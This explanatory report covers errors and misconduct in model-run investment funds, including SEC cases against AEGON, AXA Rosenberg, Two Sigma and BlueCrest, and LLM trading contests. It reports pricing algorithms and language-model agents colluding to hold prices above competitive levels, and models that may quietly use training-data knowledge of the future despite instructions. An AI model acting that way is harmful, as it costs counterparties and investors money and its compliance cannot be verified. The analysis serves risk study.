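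The second way involves a shared learning error rather than a threat. An algorithm sometimes trades aggressively, gets poor results because of random price movements, and lowers its estimate of what aggressive trading earns. It then rarely trades that way again, so it never corrects the estimate. If all the algorithms learn in the same flawed way, they all trade too cautiously, and their joint profits rise. This makes similar software at different firms a risk even when each program is too simple to model its rivals' behavior.

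In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices for competing sellers. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small, innocent-looking changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

The harm to clients is less direct here, because a fund's own investors share in the extra profit. The losses fall on whoever trades with the algorithms, which may include those investors. A pension plan with $10 million in a colluding fund may have $500 million in other funds that trade at the resulting prices. Share prices also contain less information when informed traders hold back, which makes it harder to judge what a company is worth.

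Simulated markets like these are much simpler than real ones. The algorithms meet the same few rivals repeatedly under stable conditions, while a real fund competes with thousands of traders, many of whom change their methods or leave. A newcomer who trades aggressively could take the profits that colluding algorithms forgo. Collusion seems more plausible in small markets with a few regular participants, such as those for some corporate bonds, than in shares of large US companies. An adviser looking only at its own fund would have trouble detecting collusion in any market, because the model would appear to be trading cautiously and making steady profits.

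## How do coding errors and wrong settings reach a live portfolio?

A model that makes steady profits may still contain an unnoticed mistake. A coding error makes software do something its developers didn't intend. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, input, permission or instruction in a system that otherwise works as built, such as limits that don't match a client's mandate. Either can enter during testing, at launch, or after years of trading. Mistakes made during testing are especially hard to notice because they tend to make the results look better, and few people investigate good results.

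### Data from the future

Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a strategy on information that nobody had at the time. The restated company accounts described earlier are one source, and wrong dates are another. A company whose first quarter ends on 31 March may not publish its profit until 28 April. If a database files the profit under 31 March, a simulated fund can buy the share four weeks before good results are published.

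Suppose this happens 40 times a year. Each time, the simulated fund has 2.5 percent of its money in the share, and the share rises 5 percent on the news. Each trade adds 0.125 percent to the fund, so the backtest shows about 5 percent a year that a live fund could never earn.

*OpenPM* guards against this by recording when each piece of information became available, separately from the date it describes. A company filing counts as available once the SEC's system accepted it, a news article 30 minutes after publication, and a five-minute price summary once the five minutes are over. For economic statistics, which governments often revise, the test uses the version that existed on the day of the decision.

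A language model brings future information into a backtest, because its training text covers the period being tested. Suppose a developer asks a model trained in 2025 to manage a portfolio as of February 2020. The data feed can stop on that date, but the model's training text describes the pandemic, the crash in March and the recovery. Even if the model can't reproduce a single share price, a slight preference for companies that sell vaccines or video calls would be enough to improve its results. The developer can instruct the model not to use later events, but has no good way to check that it followed the instruction.

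As a partial remedy, Ang and colleagues standardise and disguise the inputs to their agents so that the agents judge the evidence rather than recall a particular security or period. *OpenPM* withholds raw share prices, which a model might recognise. But a description of the US economy with unemployment above 14 percent and interest rates near zero points to spring 2020 even without a date. Ang and colleagues describe some of their techniques as proprietary, so outsiders can't test how well those techniques work.

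It is safer to test a model only on events after its training data ends. *OpenPM* did this by using the period from 2 March to 1 May 2026. The model with the most recent training data, Claude Opus 4.7, had a cutoff of around January 2026. But the test period has only 44 trading days, too few to distinguish skill from luck.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Luck causes a second problem when developers try many strategies and keep the best. Even if every strategy is worthless, the best of 100 will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 over five years. For a fund with 15 percent volatility, that would mean beating the risk-free rate by more than 16 percentage points a year.

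The calculation has two steps. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its average return over *T* years will typically stray from zero by its volatility divided by √*T*. Dividing by the volatility shows how far the measured ratio typically strays from zero:

1/√*T* = 1/√5 = 0.447

The second step is to find how high a Sharpe ratio the luckiest of 100 strategies is likely to show. If one strategy stays below some level with probability *p*, then 100 independent strategies all stay below it with probability *p*¹⁰⁰, which is 50 percent when *p* is 0.9931. On a bell curve, 99.31 percent of results fall below a point 2.46 standard deviations above the average. The best strategy therefore has an even chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 2.46 × 0.447 = 1.10. Averaged over many such sets of 100, the best Sharpe ratio is slightly higher, at 2.51 × 0.447 = 1.12.

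The same method gives the average for other numbers of strategies and years:

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio over 5 years | Best Sharpe ratio over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.72 |

Running longer tests helps much more than testing fewer strategies. Testing 100 strategies instead of 1,000 lowers the five-year figure by less than a quarter, while testing over 20 years instead of 5 halves it.

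A single worthless strategy would have less than a one in a hundred chance of doing this well, so the committee approving the winner needs to know how many strategies the developer tried. That number is hard to determine. If the 100 strategies are small variations on one idea, their results will be similar, and they may count as only 10 or 20 independent ones. But developers rarely count every attempt, and looking at a chart, changing a threshold and running the test again counts as trying another strategy.

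Rewriting a prompt and testing it again also counts as another try. *OpenPM* discloses that its prompts were revised on data that overlapped with the test period, and its checklist flags this kind of bias in every run. The paper also tested giving more weight to analysts whose scores had better predicted returns, but dropped the idea when it failed on new data.

The formula also shows that a 44-day test can prove little. Forty-four trading days are 0.175 of a year, so the measured Sharpe ratio typically differs from the true one by 1/√0.175, or about 2.4. When the five models in *OpenPM* rebalanced daily, the best had a Sharpe ratio of 4.3, which is less than two standard deviations above zero. A fund tracking the S&P 500 reached 2.0 over the same two months. Reducing the typical error to 0.5 would take four years. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the model, so a long test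 free of look-ahead bias may describe a model that the fund can no longer use.

### AEGON's unchecked models

AEGON USA Investment Management, which managed money for funds sold by its affiliate Transamerica, put its models into service before anyone had properly checked them. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018), the firm asked an analyst in 2010 to build models that would make the investment decisions. He had recently earned an MBA but had never managed a portfolio and had no formal training in financial modelling. The firm eventually used his models for 15 funds and insurance portfolios, and for related client accounts.

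The companies sold these products as "emotionless" and "model-driven". One told brokers and advisers that a quantitative strategy "limits the potential for human error".

People inside the group saw the danger early. In autumn 2011 internal auditors found that AEGON had no formal controls to make sure its models worked, and managers estimated they could fix this by the end of March 2012. An employee in the risk department objected to launching the Tactical Income Fund before anyone had validated its model. At a sister company that sold the strategies, staff wrote to each other that the analyst could easily make an error and that they would "take the hit".

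AEGON launched the fund anyway, with a quick review that didn't examine the model's logic or formulas. Within three days, the reviewers found that the portfolio weights did not add up to 100 percent. The firm corrected the errors found, and a year later it launched two more funds that used versions of the same model. It started a full validation only in the summer of 2013.

The firm eventually found more than 50 errors. Some formulas omitted the percent, using 1.77 instead of 1.77 percent, for example, which made the number a hundred times too large. Adding 1.77 percent to a forecast of 5 percent should give 6.77 percent, but with this error it gives 182 percent. Anyone who saw that forecast would notice the error, but the final portfolio can look ordinary if a later step only ranks the forecasts or caps each holding at 25 percent.

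AEGON concluded that the Tactical Income Fund's model was not "fit for purpose" and stopped using it in September 2013, but didn't tell investors or the fund's board. Transamerica's fund adviser knew by early March 2014 and didn't tell them either, even when the boards asked for this kind of information that spring. The prospectuses didn't mention models until March 2014, when the adviser changed them to say the funds "may" use one.

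The fund did not get a validated model until May 2014. For about eight months before that, people were presumably making decisions that investors had paid to have a model make. Investors also had the wrong idea of who was in charge, because the prospectus at first named only a senior manager who knew so little about the fund that he once refused to market it. He had asked the firm to remove his name, but its chief investment officer declined.

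A badly chosen setting caused a separate problem. Transamerica's adviser had AEGON add a rule, which the adviser called a "guideline", that cut some portfolios' share holdings when markets became volatile. AEGON predicted that a later version would leave one portfolio with an average of 59 percent in shares, although the portfolio's name and stated target both gave 75 percent. The rule protected investors from some losses but also reduced their gains when the market rose, and many had paid extra for exposure to those gains. AEGON later also found errors in how it had tested and applied the rule.

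The SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018) lists $53.3 million in disgorgement, $8 million in interest and a $36.3 million penalty, all for distribution to investors. Disgorgement takes away what a firm gained, so the total doesn't measure how much the errors cost investors. Investors may not have received the full amount. NYU Law's *AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* lists a 2024 order that sent the money left in the compensation fund to the US Treasury. Two former AEGON executives agreed to pay $65,000 and $25,000. The companies and executives settled without admitting or denying the findings.

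### One server out of eight

A correct program can still fail if someone installs it badly. Knight Capital's 2012 failure shows how much damage a bad installation can do in less than an hour, although Knight was a broker, not an adviser.

Knight had to install new order-handling code on eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that a technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old program, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated that program. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the function the old program used to detect when an order was complete.

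When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

Knight had two chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old program, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. While the losses were growing, its engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those servers too. Undoing a bad update is usually sensible, but the earlier version has to still work.

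### How AXA Rosenberg lost its risk control

The error at AXA Rosenberg lasted much longer, because the software kept producing plausible portfolios. The firm managed money for institutions with a model that made decisions largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes the model's three parts. The Alpha Model judged how attractive each share was, based on the company's earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated both specific risk, which comes from a single company, and common factor risk, which affects many shares because they have something in common, such as an industry or country. The Optimizer then weighed the forecasts against the risks and recommended a portfolio.

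In April 2007 the firm introduced a new Risk Model. Some of its components sent figures to the Optimizer as decimals and others as percentages, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals first. Two programmers made a mistake in the code linking the Risk Model to the Optimizer, so the conversion didn't happen. A common factor risk of 20 percent would arrive as 0.20, and the Optimizer would treat it as 0.20 percent. This made the risk a hundred times too small, the reverse of AEGON's mistake with 1.77.

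An example shows why this mattered. Suppose the Optimizer is comparing two portfolios of 50 equally weighted shares. Each share has a specific risk of 30 percent, and each industry has a risk of 20 percent. If these risks are all independent, the specific risks largely cancel out and come to 30/√50, or 4.2 percent of each portfolio. The industry risk depends on how the portfolio spreads its holdings:

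| Portfolio | True volatility | Volatility with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shares in one industry | √(4.2² + 20²) = 20.4% | 4.2% |
| 50 shares across ten industries | √(4.2² + 6.3²) = 7.6% | 4.2% |

With the error, the two portfolios look equally safe, so the risk estimate would not stop the Optimizer from putting everything into whichever industry had the best forecasts.

Before AXA Rosenberg found the mistake in its code, clients complained that their portfolios were performing badly and had too much money in certain industries. The firm's simulations before the launch hadn't revealed the mistake, and nobody independent had reviewed the programmers' code. Bad results were also easy to blame on the 2008 financial crisis.

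### Ten months of silence

An employee found the error in June 2009, when he compared the 2007 Risk Model with its planned replacement and got unexpected results. He presented his findings to colleagues and wanted to fix the code immediately.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the others at the meeting to keep quiet about the error and leave it alone until the new Risk Model was ready. When the employee asked whether to tell the global chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no. He had written the original model and owned or controlled 21 percent of the company, so he stood to lose money and reputation if clients found out.

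| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The new Risk Model goes into service with the error |
| Late June 2009 | An employee reports the error, and Rosenberg orders silence |
| Early September 2009 | Staff admit the error to a London team that was close to finding it |
| 24 September 2009 | The investment committee approves a fix for US portfolios, though some members don't know it corrects an error |
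| Late October to early November 2009 | The firm fixes its other portfolios |
| Late November 2009 | An employee tells the global chief executive |
| 31 March 2010 | The firm tells SEC examiners, who had arrived that day |
| 15 April 2010 | The firm tells its clients |

Meanwhile, the firm gave clients false explanations. In July 2009 it blamed a client's poor results on market volatility, and in August it told another client that the disabled part of the risk control was working. When a director asked about the model's performance in October, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

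The firm's policy already required staff to report any control failure that caused a loss of $25,000 or more to senior management. The average affected portfolio lost about $357,000. But only Rosenberg and a small group around him had full access to the code, and none of the group was responsible for compliance.

### What did the delay cost?

The error affected 608 of AXA Rosenberg's 1,421 portfolios and cost them $216,806,864. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, calculated the loss for AXA Rosenberg. For each month until AXA Rosenberg fixed the code, it estimated how much extra common factor risk a portfolio had taken because of the error, and how much this had added to or subtracted from its return.

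The $217 million total therefore includes losses from before and after the discovery, and the SEC didn't separate them. The error went undiscovered for most of the time it existed, so the SEC (2011) can't be right to attribute the whole amount to the late disclosure, as it did in a press release.

If the losses built up evenly from mid-April 2007, they can be roughly divided between the period before the error was discovered and the delay in fixing it. In US portfolios, the error lasted about 26 months before the discovery and three months after it, so the delay would account for about 10 percent of the loss. In the other portfolios, it lasted more than four months after the discovery, so the delay would account for about 14 percent. The delay would then have cost clients between $22 million and $30 million, and the error would have cost them about $190 million before it was discovered.

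The true split could be very different. The losses almost certainly did not build up evenly, because the period includes the worst of the financial crisis and because too much exposure to an industry raises returns in months when that industry does well. Even an honest firm would have needed some time to test a correction.

The firm's silence also harmed clients in ways this total doesn't include. Clients didn't learn what had happened until five to seven months after the fix. In the meantime, they paid fees and decided whether to stay with the firm based on false information. A client who left in 2009 because of poor results would not have known to ask for compensation.

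The firm repaid the full loss and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2012) called these its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. It took no action against a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive and then helped the investigators.

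The SEC faulted the firm for weak controls over its code, but it charged Rosenberg with fraud for hiding the error and delaying the fix. If he had allowed the repair in June 2009 and told clients, he would probably have kept his career, though the firm would still have faced a very large bill.

### Language models with real money

The wording given to a language-model agent can introduce an error even when the code is correct. Some of the clearest examples come from Alpha Arena, a public contest run by Nof1, an AI research company. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts with borrowed funds. The models received the same instructions and data and traded without human help for just over two weeks.

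Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent and a DeepSeek model about 5 percent. The other four lost between 31 and 63 percent, with GPT-5 in last place. Together the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $43,000.

Nof1 found two problems with its own prompts while preparing the contest. First, the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest and labeled them that way, but several models still read them from oldest to newest. A price that had fallen from $110 to $100 then looked like one that had risen from $100 to $110, so a model with a strategy of buying rising assets would buy falling ones. Nof1 fixed this by reversing the list. Second, the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" as if they meant the same thing, so models made inconsistent assumptions about how much they could spend.

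An ordinary software test would not catch either problem, because every number in the prompt was correct and the program ran without errors. People can misread a table too, but they usually ask when a term is unclear. An agent that trades every few minutes is more likely to pick a meaning and continue.

The ranking of the models is much weaker evidence than these findings. Each model had one account in one volatile market, and borrowing magnified the effects of both luck and skill. *OpenPM*, which used simulated money, shows how easily a ranking can change. GPT-5 did best when each model built one portfolio and held it for two months, but came last of five when the models rebalanced daily over the same period.

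Nof1 ran a second round in late 2025, in which models traded US shares under four different sets of rules. An unreleased version of xAI's Grok reportedly won and was the only model to make money overall. Varying the rules was an improvement because it showed whether a model's success depended on one particular prompt, but this round also lasted only about two weeks.

### The same prompt, a different answer

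Investigators who suspect an error in ordinary code can rerun it with the same inputs and get the same wrong answer. The employee at AXA Rosenberg could compare the old and new risk models because both gave stable results. Rerunning a language model may not reproduce an error. Ang and colleagues warn that identical prompts can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

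Rounding can make a language model respond differently to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and at temperature zero it always picks the option with the highest score. It computes each score by adding up many numbers, and computers round as they add. With only three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling. If two words have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes after that may change too.

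This means a fund can't explain a trade later from the saved prompt alone. Ang and colleagues also record the model version, its settings and the agents' written reasoning. *OpenPM* saved the analysts' reports once and gave the same copies to every model that built portfolios. It also produced three sets of reports with each analyst model, because a single set could be unusual.

A vendor's update to the model can cause a larger and more lasting change, called version drift. *OpenPM* gives some idea of how much can depend on one component. Portfolios that DeepSeek V3.2 built from the largest pool of shares returned an average of 2.2 percent when it used its own analyst reports, and 11.1 percent over the same period when it used reports from GPT-5. A routine update would probably matter less than switching to another company's model, but the fund's staff may not be looking for it.

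Keeping the same version throughout each review cycle, as Ang and colleagues do, gives the fund time to test the next one. If a portfolio weight varies by about one percentage point from run to run and the adviser runs each version 32 times, the difference between the two averages will typically be off by √(1/32 + 1/32), or 0.25 points. A real change of half a point would usually be visible. The 44-agent pipeline takes only minutes to run, so the time required is not a good reason to skip this test.

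### Checks that would have caught these errors

Most of these errors would have shown up in a simple test, often one that takes less than a day:

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead bias | Delay all the data by a few days and repeat the backtest. If most of the profit disappears, examine the dates. |
| Best of 100 backtests | Log every version tried, and keep back some data to test the final choice once. |
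| AEGON's formulas | Confirm that the weights add up to 100 percent, then have a second person rebuild the model from its written description. |
| Knight's missing update | Compare the code on all eight servers, and stop automatically if orders going out exceed orders coming in. |
| AXA Rosenberg's scaling error | Double the risk of one industry and see whether the recommended portfolio changes. |
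| Prices read in the wrong order | Have the model state the latest price and the direction of the trend before it trades. |
| A changed model version | Run the old and new versions many times on the same past decisions. |

The check for AXA Rosenberg is especially useful because it works even when nobody suspects a particular mistake. If a risk control works, changing its inputs should change the portfolio. A developer can test every component this way, including a language model. For example, if an agent is supposed to consider the news, replacing good news with bad should change its decision at least some of the time.

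The delay test for look-ahead bias is less decisive, because some strategies without the bias depend on reacting quickly and will also lose money if their data arrive late. The test indicates where to look, but someone still has to trace the dates of individual records.

Each of these three firms failed to act on a warning, so better tests would not have been enough. AEGON's auditors reported the missing controls almost two years before the firm stopped using the model. Knight's emails began about 90 minutes before the market opened. At AXA Rosenberg, the employee who found the error knew how to fix it, but the chairman overruled him.

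It therefore makes sense to decide in advance who must act on a failed check and how quickly. Knight's software could have stopped trading automatically once its position passed a limit. The firm had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to the system sending the orders. AEGON could have required its risk department's approval before any launch. AXA Rosenberg's settlement required it to let staff report violations anonymously to a compliance committee. If that option had existed in June 2009, the employee could have reported the error without Rosenberg's permission.

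## How do people turn a model-run fund to their own benefit?

The chairman of AXA Rosenberg hid an error that two programmers had made by accident. According to regulators, people at other firms have changed a model on purpose, or set up a fund based on what it would earn them. They did this by controlling a model's settings, the assignment of traders, the amount of cash in a portfolio, or the prices at which a fund valued its own holdings, so they didn't have to pick any shares.

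### The unlocked database at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a large New York investment firm, uses computer models to forecast prices and trades on the forecasts. According to the SEC's January 2025 order against the firm, Two Sigma protected its models' code against unapproved changes but kept some of the models' parameters in a separate database that many employees could edit freely.

Before a model went live, Two Sigma checked how closely its forecasts correlated with those of the firm's existing models. A model that repeats what the firm already knows adds risk without adding information. The models therefore had a decorrelation parameter, which controlled how much of the overlap to remove. A simple version of such a formula, not necessarily the one Two Sigma used, would be:

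*new forecast* = *f* − *d* × *b* × *g*

Here *f* is the new model's raw forecast for a share, *g* is the existing models' combined forecast, and *b* is the amount of *g* that *f* contains. The decorrelation parameter *d* sets how much of this overlap the formula removes, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

Suppose a modeler's raw forecast is *f* = 0.9*g* + 0.44*e*, where *g* is the existing forecasts and *e* is the modeler's own idea, which is uncorrelated with *g*. All three have the same variance. The existing forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with later returns, which can be enough to make money across thousands of trades. The modeler's idea has a correlation of only 0.01. Setting *d* to 1 leaves only the idea, so the model's correlation with returns is 0.01. Setting *d* to 0 keeps the copied part too, and the correlation is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.44 × 0.01, or about 0.049.

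Changing one number therefore makes the model look almost five times as accurate, although the model contains nothing new. If the firm pays modelers for what their models add and believes the formula still removes the overlap, it will pay this modeler for colleagues' forecasts.

The change also affects what clients own. Suppose the firm adds the old and new forecasts and buys in proportion to the total. When the existing models' forecast for a share is 1, an independent model adds nothing on average, so the total is 1. A model that copies them adds 0.9, which brings the total to 1.9, and the fund buys almost twice as much as the firm intended.

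### What Two Sigma knew

Two Sigma's staff had recognised the danger by March 2019. ThinkAdvisor reports that, according to the SEC, employees had warned that numerous colleagues had unfettered access to the database, but the firm waited four years to deal with the problem.

In May 2022 a Two Sigma employee accidentally overwrote parameters for live models in the firm's database. The same access allowed deliberate changes, and the SEC alleges that another employee had already been making them for about six months. Two Sigma also had a ticket system for requesting parameter changes, but it carried out the requests without reviewing them. A ticket can help an investigator find out later who requested a change, but it doesn't prevent a bad change and may make one look approved.

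The modeler altered 14 models in total. Some of the firm's funds and client accounts made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others made about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The charges also covered a failure to supervise the modeler and violations of a rule that protects whistleblowers (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The firm had asked departing employees to declare that they hadn't filed complaints with government agencies.

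Together, the accounts gained a net $235 million or more. That is plausible, because the changes made the firm trade more heavily on forecasts that already worked. But a client who lost $5 million gets nothing from another client's gain, and neither had agreed to the larger positions. Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment* reports gains of $450 million, including gains in funds in which employees invest. If that is right, the changes made money for some of Two Sigma's own staff while losing money for outside clients.

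### The charges against Jian Wu

In September 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma, over these changes. Their claims are allegations, and he is presumed innocent of the criminal charges.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. After the firm approved and released the models, he allegedly changed their parameters secretly. When the firm found out, he allegedly made more changes to conceal the earlier ones.

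The SEC alleges that the changes made his models effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. According to the SEC's complaint, as quoted by Investment Executive, this mattered for his pay because the firm believed his models were producing "substantially more alpha not captured by the firm's other models".

Wu earned $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million in 2022. Prosecutors say his 2022 pay was inflated and that he spent part of it on a Manhattan apartment. Even if the changes caused the whole increase, his gain of about $20 million would be only an eighth of what the affected clients lost.

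Wu had already denied responsibility for the losses in a December 2023 court filing. He blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's order against the firm largely supports him on the controls, but weak controls only explain how someone could make the changes. His point about common practice may matter more, because prosecutors have to prove intent. If many researchers did so, an unapproved change is not enough to show that he meant to deceive anyone. If prosecutors can prove the alleged attempt to conceal the changes, it would be much harder to explain as common practice.

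The criminal charges are wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In the civil case, the SEC wants Wu to give up his gains, pay a penalty and stay out of the advisory industry. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and there appears to be no public report of an arrest or judgment since. A US criminal trial normally can't begin without the defendant, so a jury may not hear the case for years.

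### BlueCrest's two funds

Two Sigma says an employee deceived it. At BlueCrest Capital Management, a London hedge fund firm, the people in charge made the decisions and had the most to gain from them.

In October 2011 BlueCrest launched a fund for its own partners and employees, with strategies similar to those of its flagship fund for outside clients. It then moved many of its best traders from the clients' fund to the new one. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2025), 27 portfolio managers had moved by the end of 2015, counting each trading book as a separate manager. Twenty of them had a financial interest in the new fund.

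After the moves, some of the capital in the clients' fund needed a new manager. BlueCrest gave much of it to a partly automated program called Rates Management Trading (RMT), which tried to copy, after a delay, the trades of people who had moved to the internal fund. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, the SEC's view was that without RMT, BlueCrest could not have moved so many traders and still kept the clients' capital invested.

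Debevoise's *Regulatory Risks for Not Disclosing Trading Algorithms* (2021) gives more of the SEC's findings. RMT managed between 17 and 52 percent of the clients' fund. It traded a day late, and sometimes up to four, because BlueCrest considered copying in real time too expensive and inefficient. An internal report on RMT's first year found that each day of delay cost 8 percent of the profit. At that rate, a trade that earned BlueCrest's partners $1 million would earn clients roughly $700,000 if RMT copied it four days later. RMT made money overall, but it typically missed its profit target by $25 million a month.

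BlueCrest also had a reason to use RMT even if it made less money for clients than human traders would, because the firm didn't have to share RMT's performance fees with a trader. Suppose human traders make $100 million for clients and the firm charges a 20 percent performance fee. The firm collects $20 million, pays the traders $12 million, and keeps $8 million. If a program makes only $60 million, the fee falls to $12 million, but the firm keeps all of it. The firm earns $4 million more, while the clients' profit after fees falls from $80 million to $48 million.

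The executives' own investments were a stronger incentive. According to the SEC (2020), the members of the committee that made these decisions owned 93 percent of the internal fund. Their stake peaked at $1.79 billion, compared with about $619 million in the clients' fund.

BlueCrest told its clients very little of this. It told the fund's independent directors that an algorithmic "project" was in the early stages of development, although the program was already trading. The DESK's *BlueCrest hit by £40m fine by FCA* describes an April 2012 email in which a senior manager asked whether the firm should tell investors and regulators how many portfolio managers had moved, but the firm made no additional disclosure.

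The main safeguard against the conflict was that senior people with a duty to the clients chose where each manager worked. But these senior people were also invested in the internal fund. The FCA concluded that the safeguard was ineffective and made the conflict worse.

BlueCrest agreed to pay $170 million to settle the SEC's case in 2020, without admitting or denying the findings. The FCA issued a decision against the firm in 2021 and, after years of appeals, secured $101 million for investors outside the US in October 2025. It publicly censured BlueCrest instead of fining it. BlueCrest said it did not accept the FCA's findings.

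These clients were paying for the human traders' own work, and they couldn't object to being switched to an algorithm that copied the traders because they didn't know about it. Using such an algorithm wasn't wrong in itself, and a cheaper fund that did so openly might have found willing investors.

### Cash in Schwab's robo-adviser

A robo-adviser's owner can profit from the mix of assets the service gives every client. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) concerns Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which charged no advisory fee. The service kept from about 6 percent to nearly 30 percent of each portfolio in cash. Schwab placed the cash with an affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

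Suppose a client has $100,000 in the service, with 10 percent in cash. If the bank earns 2.5 percent on the $10,000 and pays the client 0.1 percent, it keeps $240 a year. That is 0.24 percent of the portfolio, close to the 0.25 percent that some competing robo-advisers charged openly.

The cost to the client depends on what they would have held instead. If the $10,000 had been in shares that returned 6 percent, the client would have earned $590 more. But shares are riskier than cash, so something like short-term government bonds is a fairer comparison. If those paid 2 percent, holding cash cost the client $190.

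Schwab's own analyses showed that holding the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions, even at the same level of risk. From March 2015 to November 2018, it told clients that a "disciplined" method determined the amount of cash and advertised the service as having no hidden fees. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying them.

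Tests for coding errors would not have helped here, because the software did exactly what Schwab wanted. Clients could see the cash in their accounts, but not how much Schwab earned from it or that the firm's own analysis had weighed against holding it. A client comparing robo-advisers would have needed to ask how the firm makes money from each asset class, and few people opening an account online would think of that.

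### Infinity Q and the price of a swap

James Velissaris, the founder of Infinity Q Capital Management, controlled the prices that determined his funds' reported returns. The funds had to use a model to value their variance swaps, which are private contracts that pay out according to how much a price moves.

FX News Group's *CFTC asks Court to impose $66M fine on Infinity Q founder* reports that Velissaris told investors that Bloomberg's valuation service priced the swaps independently. According to the SEC's complaint, however, he changed computer code in the service's models, entered inputs he knew were wrong, and selected models he knew were unsuitable.

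A manager can earn a larger fee by changing one input to the fund's valuation model. Suppose a swap pays the fund $10,000 for every point by which the coming year's variance exceeds 400. If the market expects a volatility of 20 percent, the expected variance is 20², or 400, and the swap is worth nothing. If the manager enters 25 percent instead, the expected variance is 625, and the model values the swap at $2.25 million, ignoring interest. A 20 percent performance fee on that gain is $450,000.

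The SEC alleged in *James Velissaris* (2022) that Velissaris overvalued the funds' assets by more than $1 billion and collected over $26 million in profit distributions. The CFTC (2022), which regulates US derivatives markets, alleged that the fraud grew during the pandemic's market turmoil. Velissaris pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Inflated prices harm investors even before anyone discovers them. Suppose two investors each own half of a fund that reports $100 million in assets but really has $80 million. If one leaves and receives $50 million, the other is left with $30 million. At an accurate price, each half would have been worth $40 million.

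Outsiders can sometimes catch a false valuation without rebuilding the model. Suppose a fund has taken the opposite side of the swap, so it gains $10,000 for every point the year's variance is below 400 and loses $10,000 for every point above. Volatility over the first half of the year is 30 percent, a variance of 900. Even if the price doesn't move in the second half, the variance for the year will be 450 and the fund will lose $500,000. If the fund reports a gain on this swap at midyear, the report has to be wrong.

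This check works only if the contract's terms are genuine. The Justice Department found that Velissaris gave the funds' auditor altered term sheets to support his figures. The firm also had a valuation committee, but the SEC charged one member, Scott Lindell, with failing to act on multiple warning signs. FX News Group's *SEC obtains judgment against Infinity Q’s former senior officer* reports that the SEC later obtained a final judgment against him.

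False valuations could do even more damage in a fund run by an AI than they did at Infinity Q, where an AI did not make the investment decisions. Inflated prices can make an asset look steady and profitable. An optimiser that relied on those prices would buy more of the asset, and the fund would appear to be well within every limit based on volatility or drawdown.

### Advertising an AI that isn't there

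BlueCrest hid an algorithm from its clients. Some advisers have done the reverse and advertised AI they didn't have.

In March 2024, the SEC brought its first two cases against investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI. Delphia, based in Toronto, had claimed that it fed its clients' data into an AI that could predict which companies were about to succeed. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Delphia had admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it hadn't built the algorithm, but it kept making the claim. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not back this up. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

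These sums are small compared with those in the other cases, and the false claims may not have made anyone's portfolio worse, but they probably brought in clients. Honest competitors are at a disadvantage because a working system needs data, engineers and years of testing, while a claim about AI costs almost nothing.

Later cases have involved much larger losses. In April 2025 the SEC charged Ramil Palafox, the founder of PGI Global, with raising about $198 million from investors around the world and misusing more than $57 million of it. His sales pitch included a supposed AI-powered trading platform. He pleaded guilty to related criminal charges later that year. In December 2025 the SEC sued a group of online investment clubs and supposed crypto trading platforms that had allegedly taken at least $14 million from the public. The clubs had attracted people with tips supposedly generated by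 AI.

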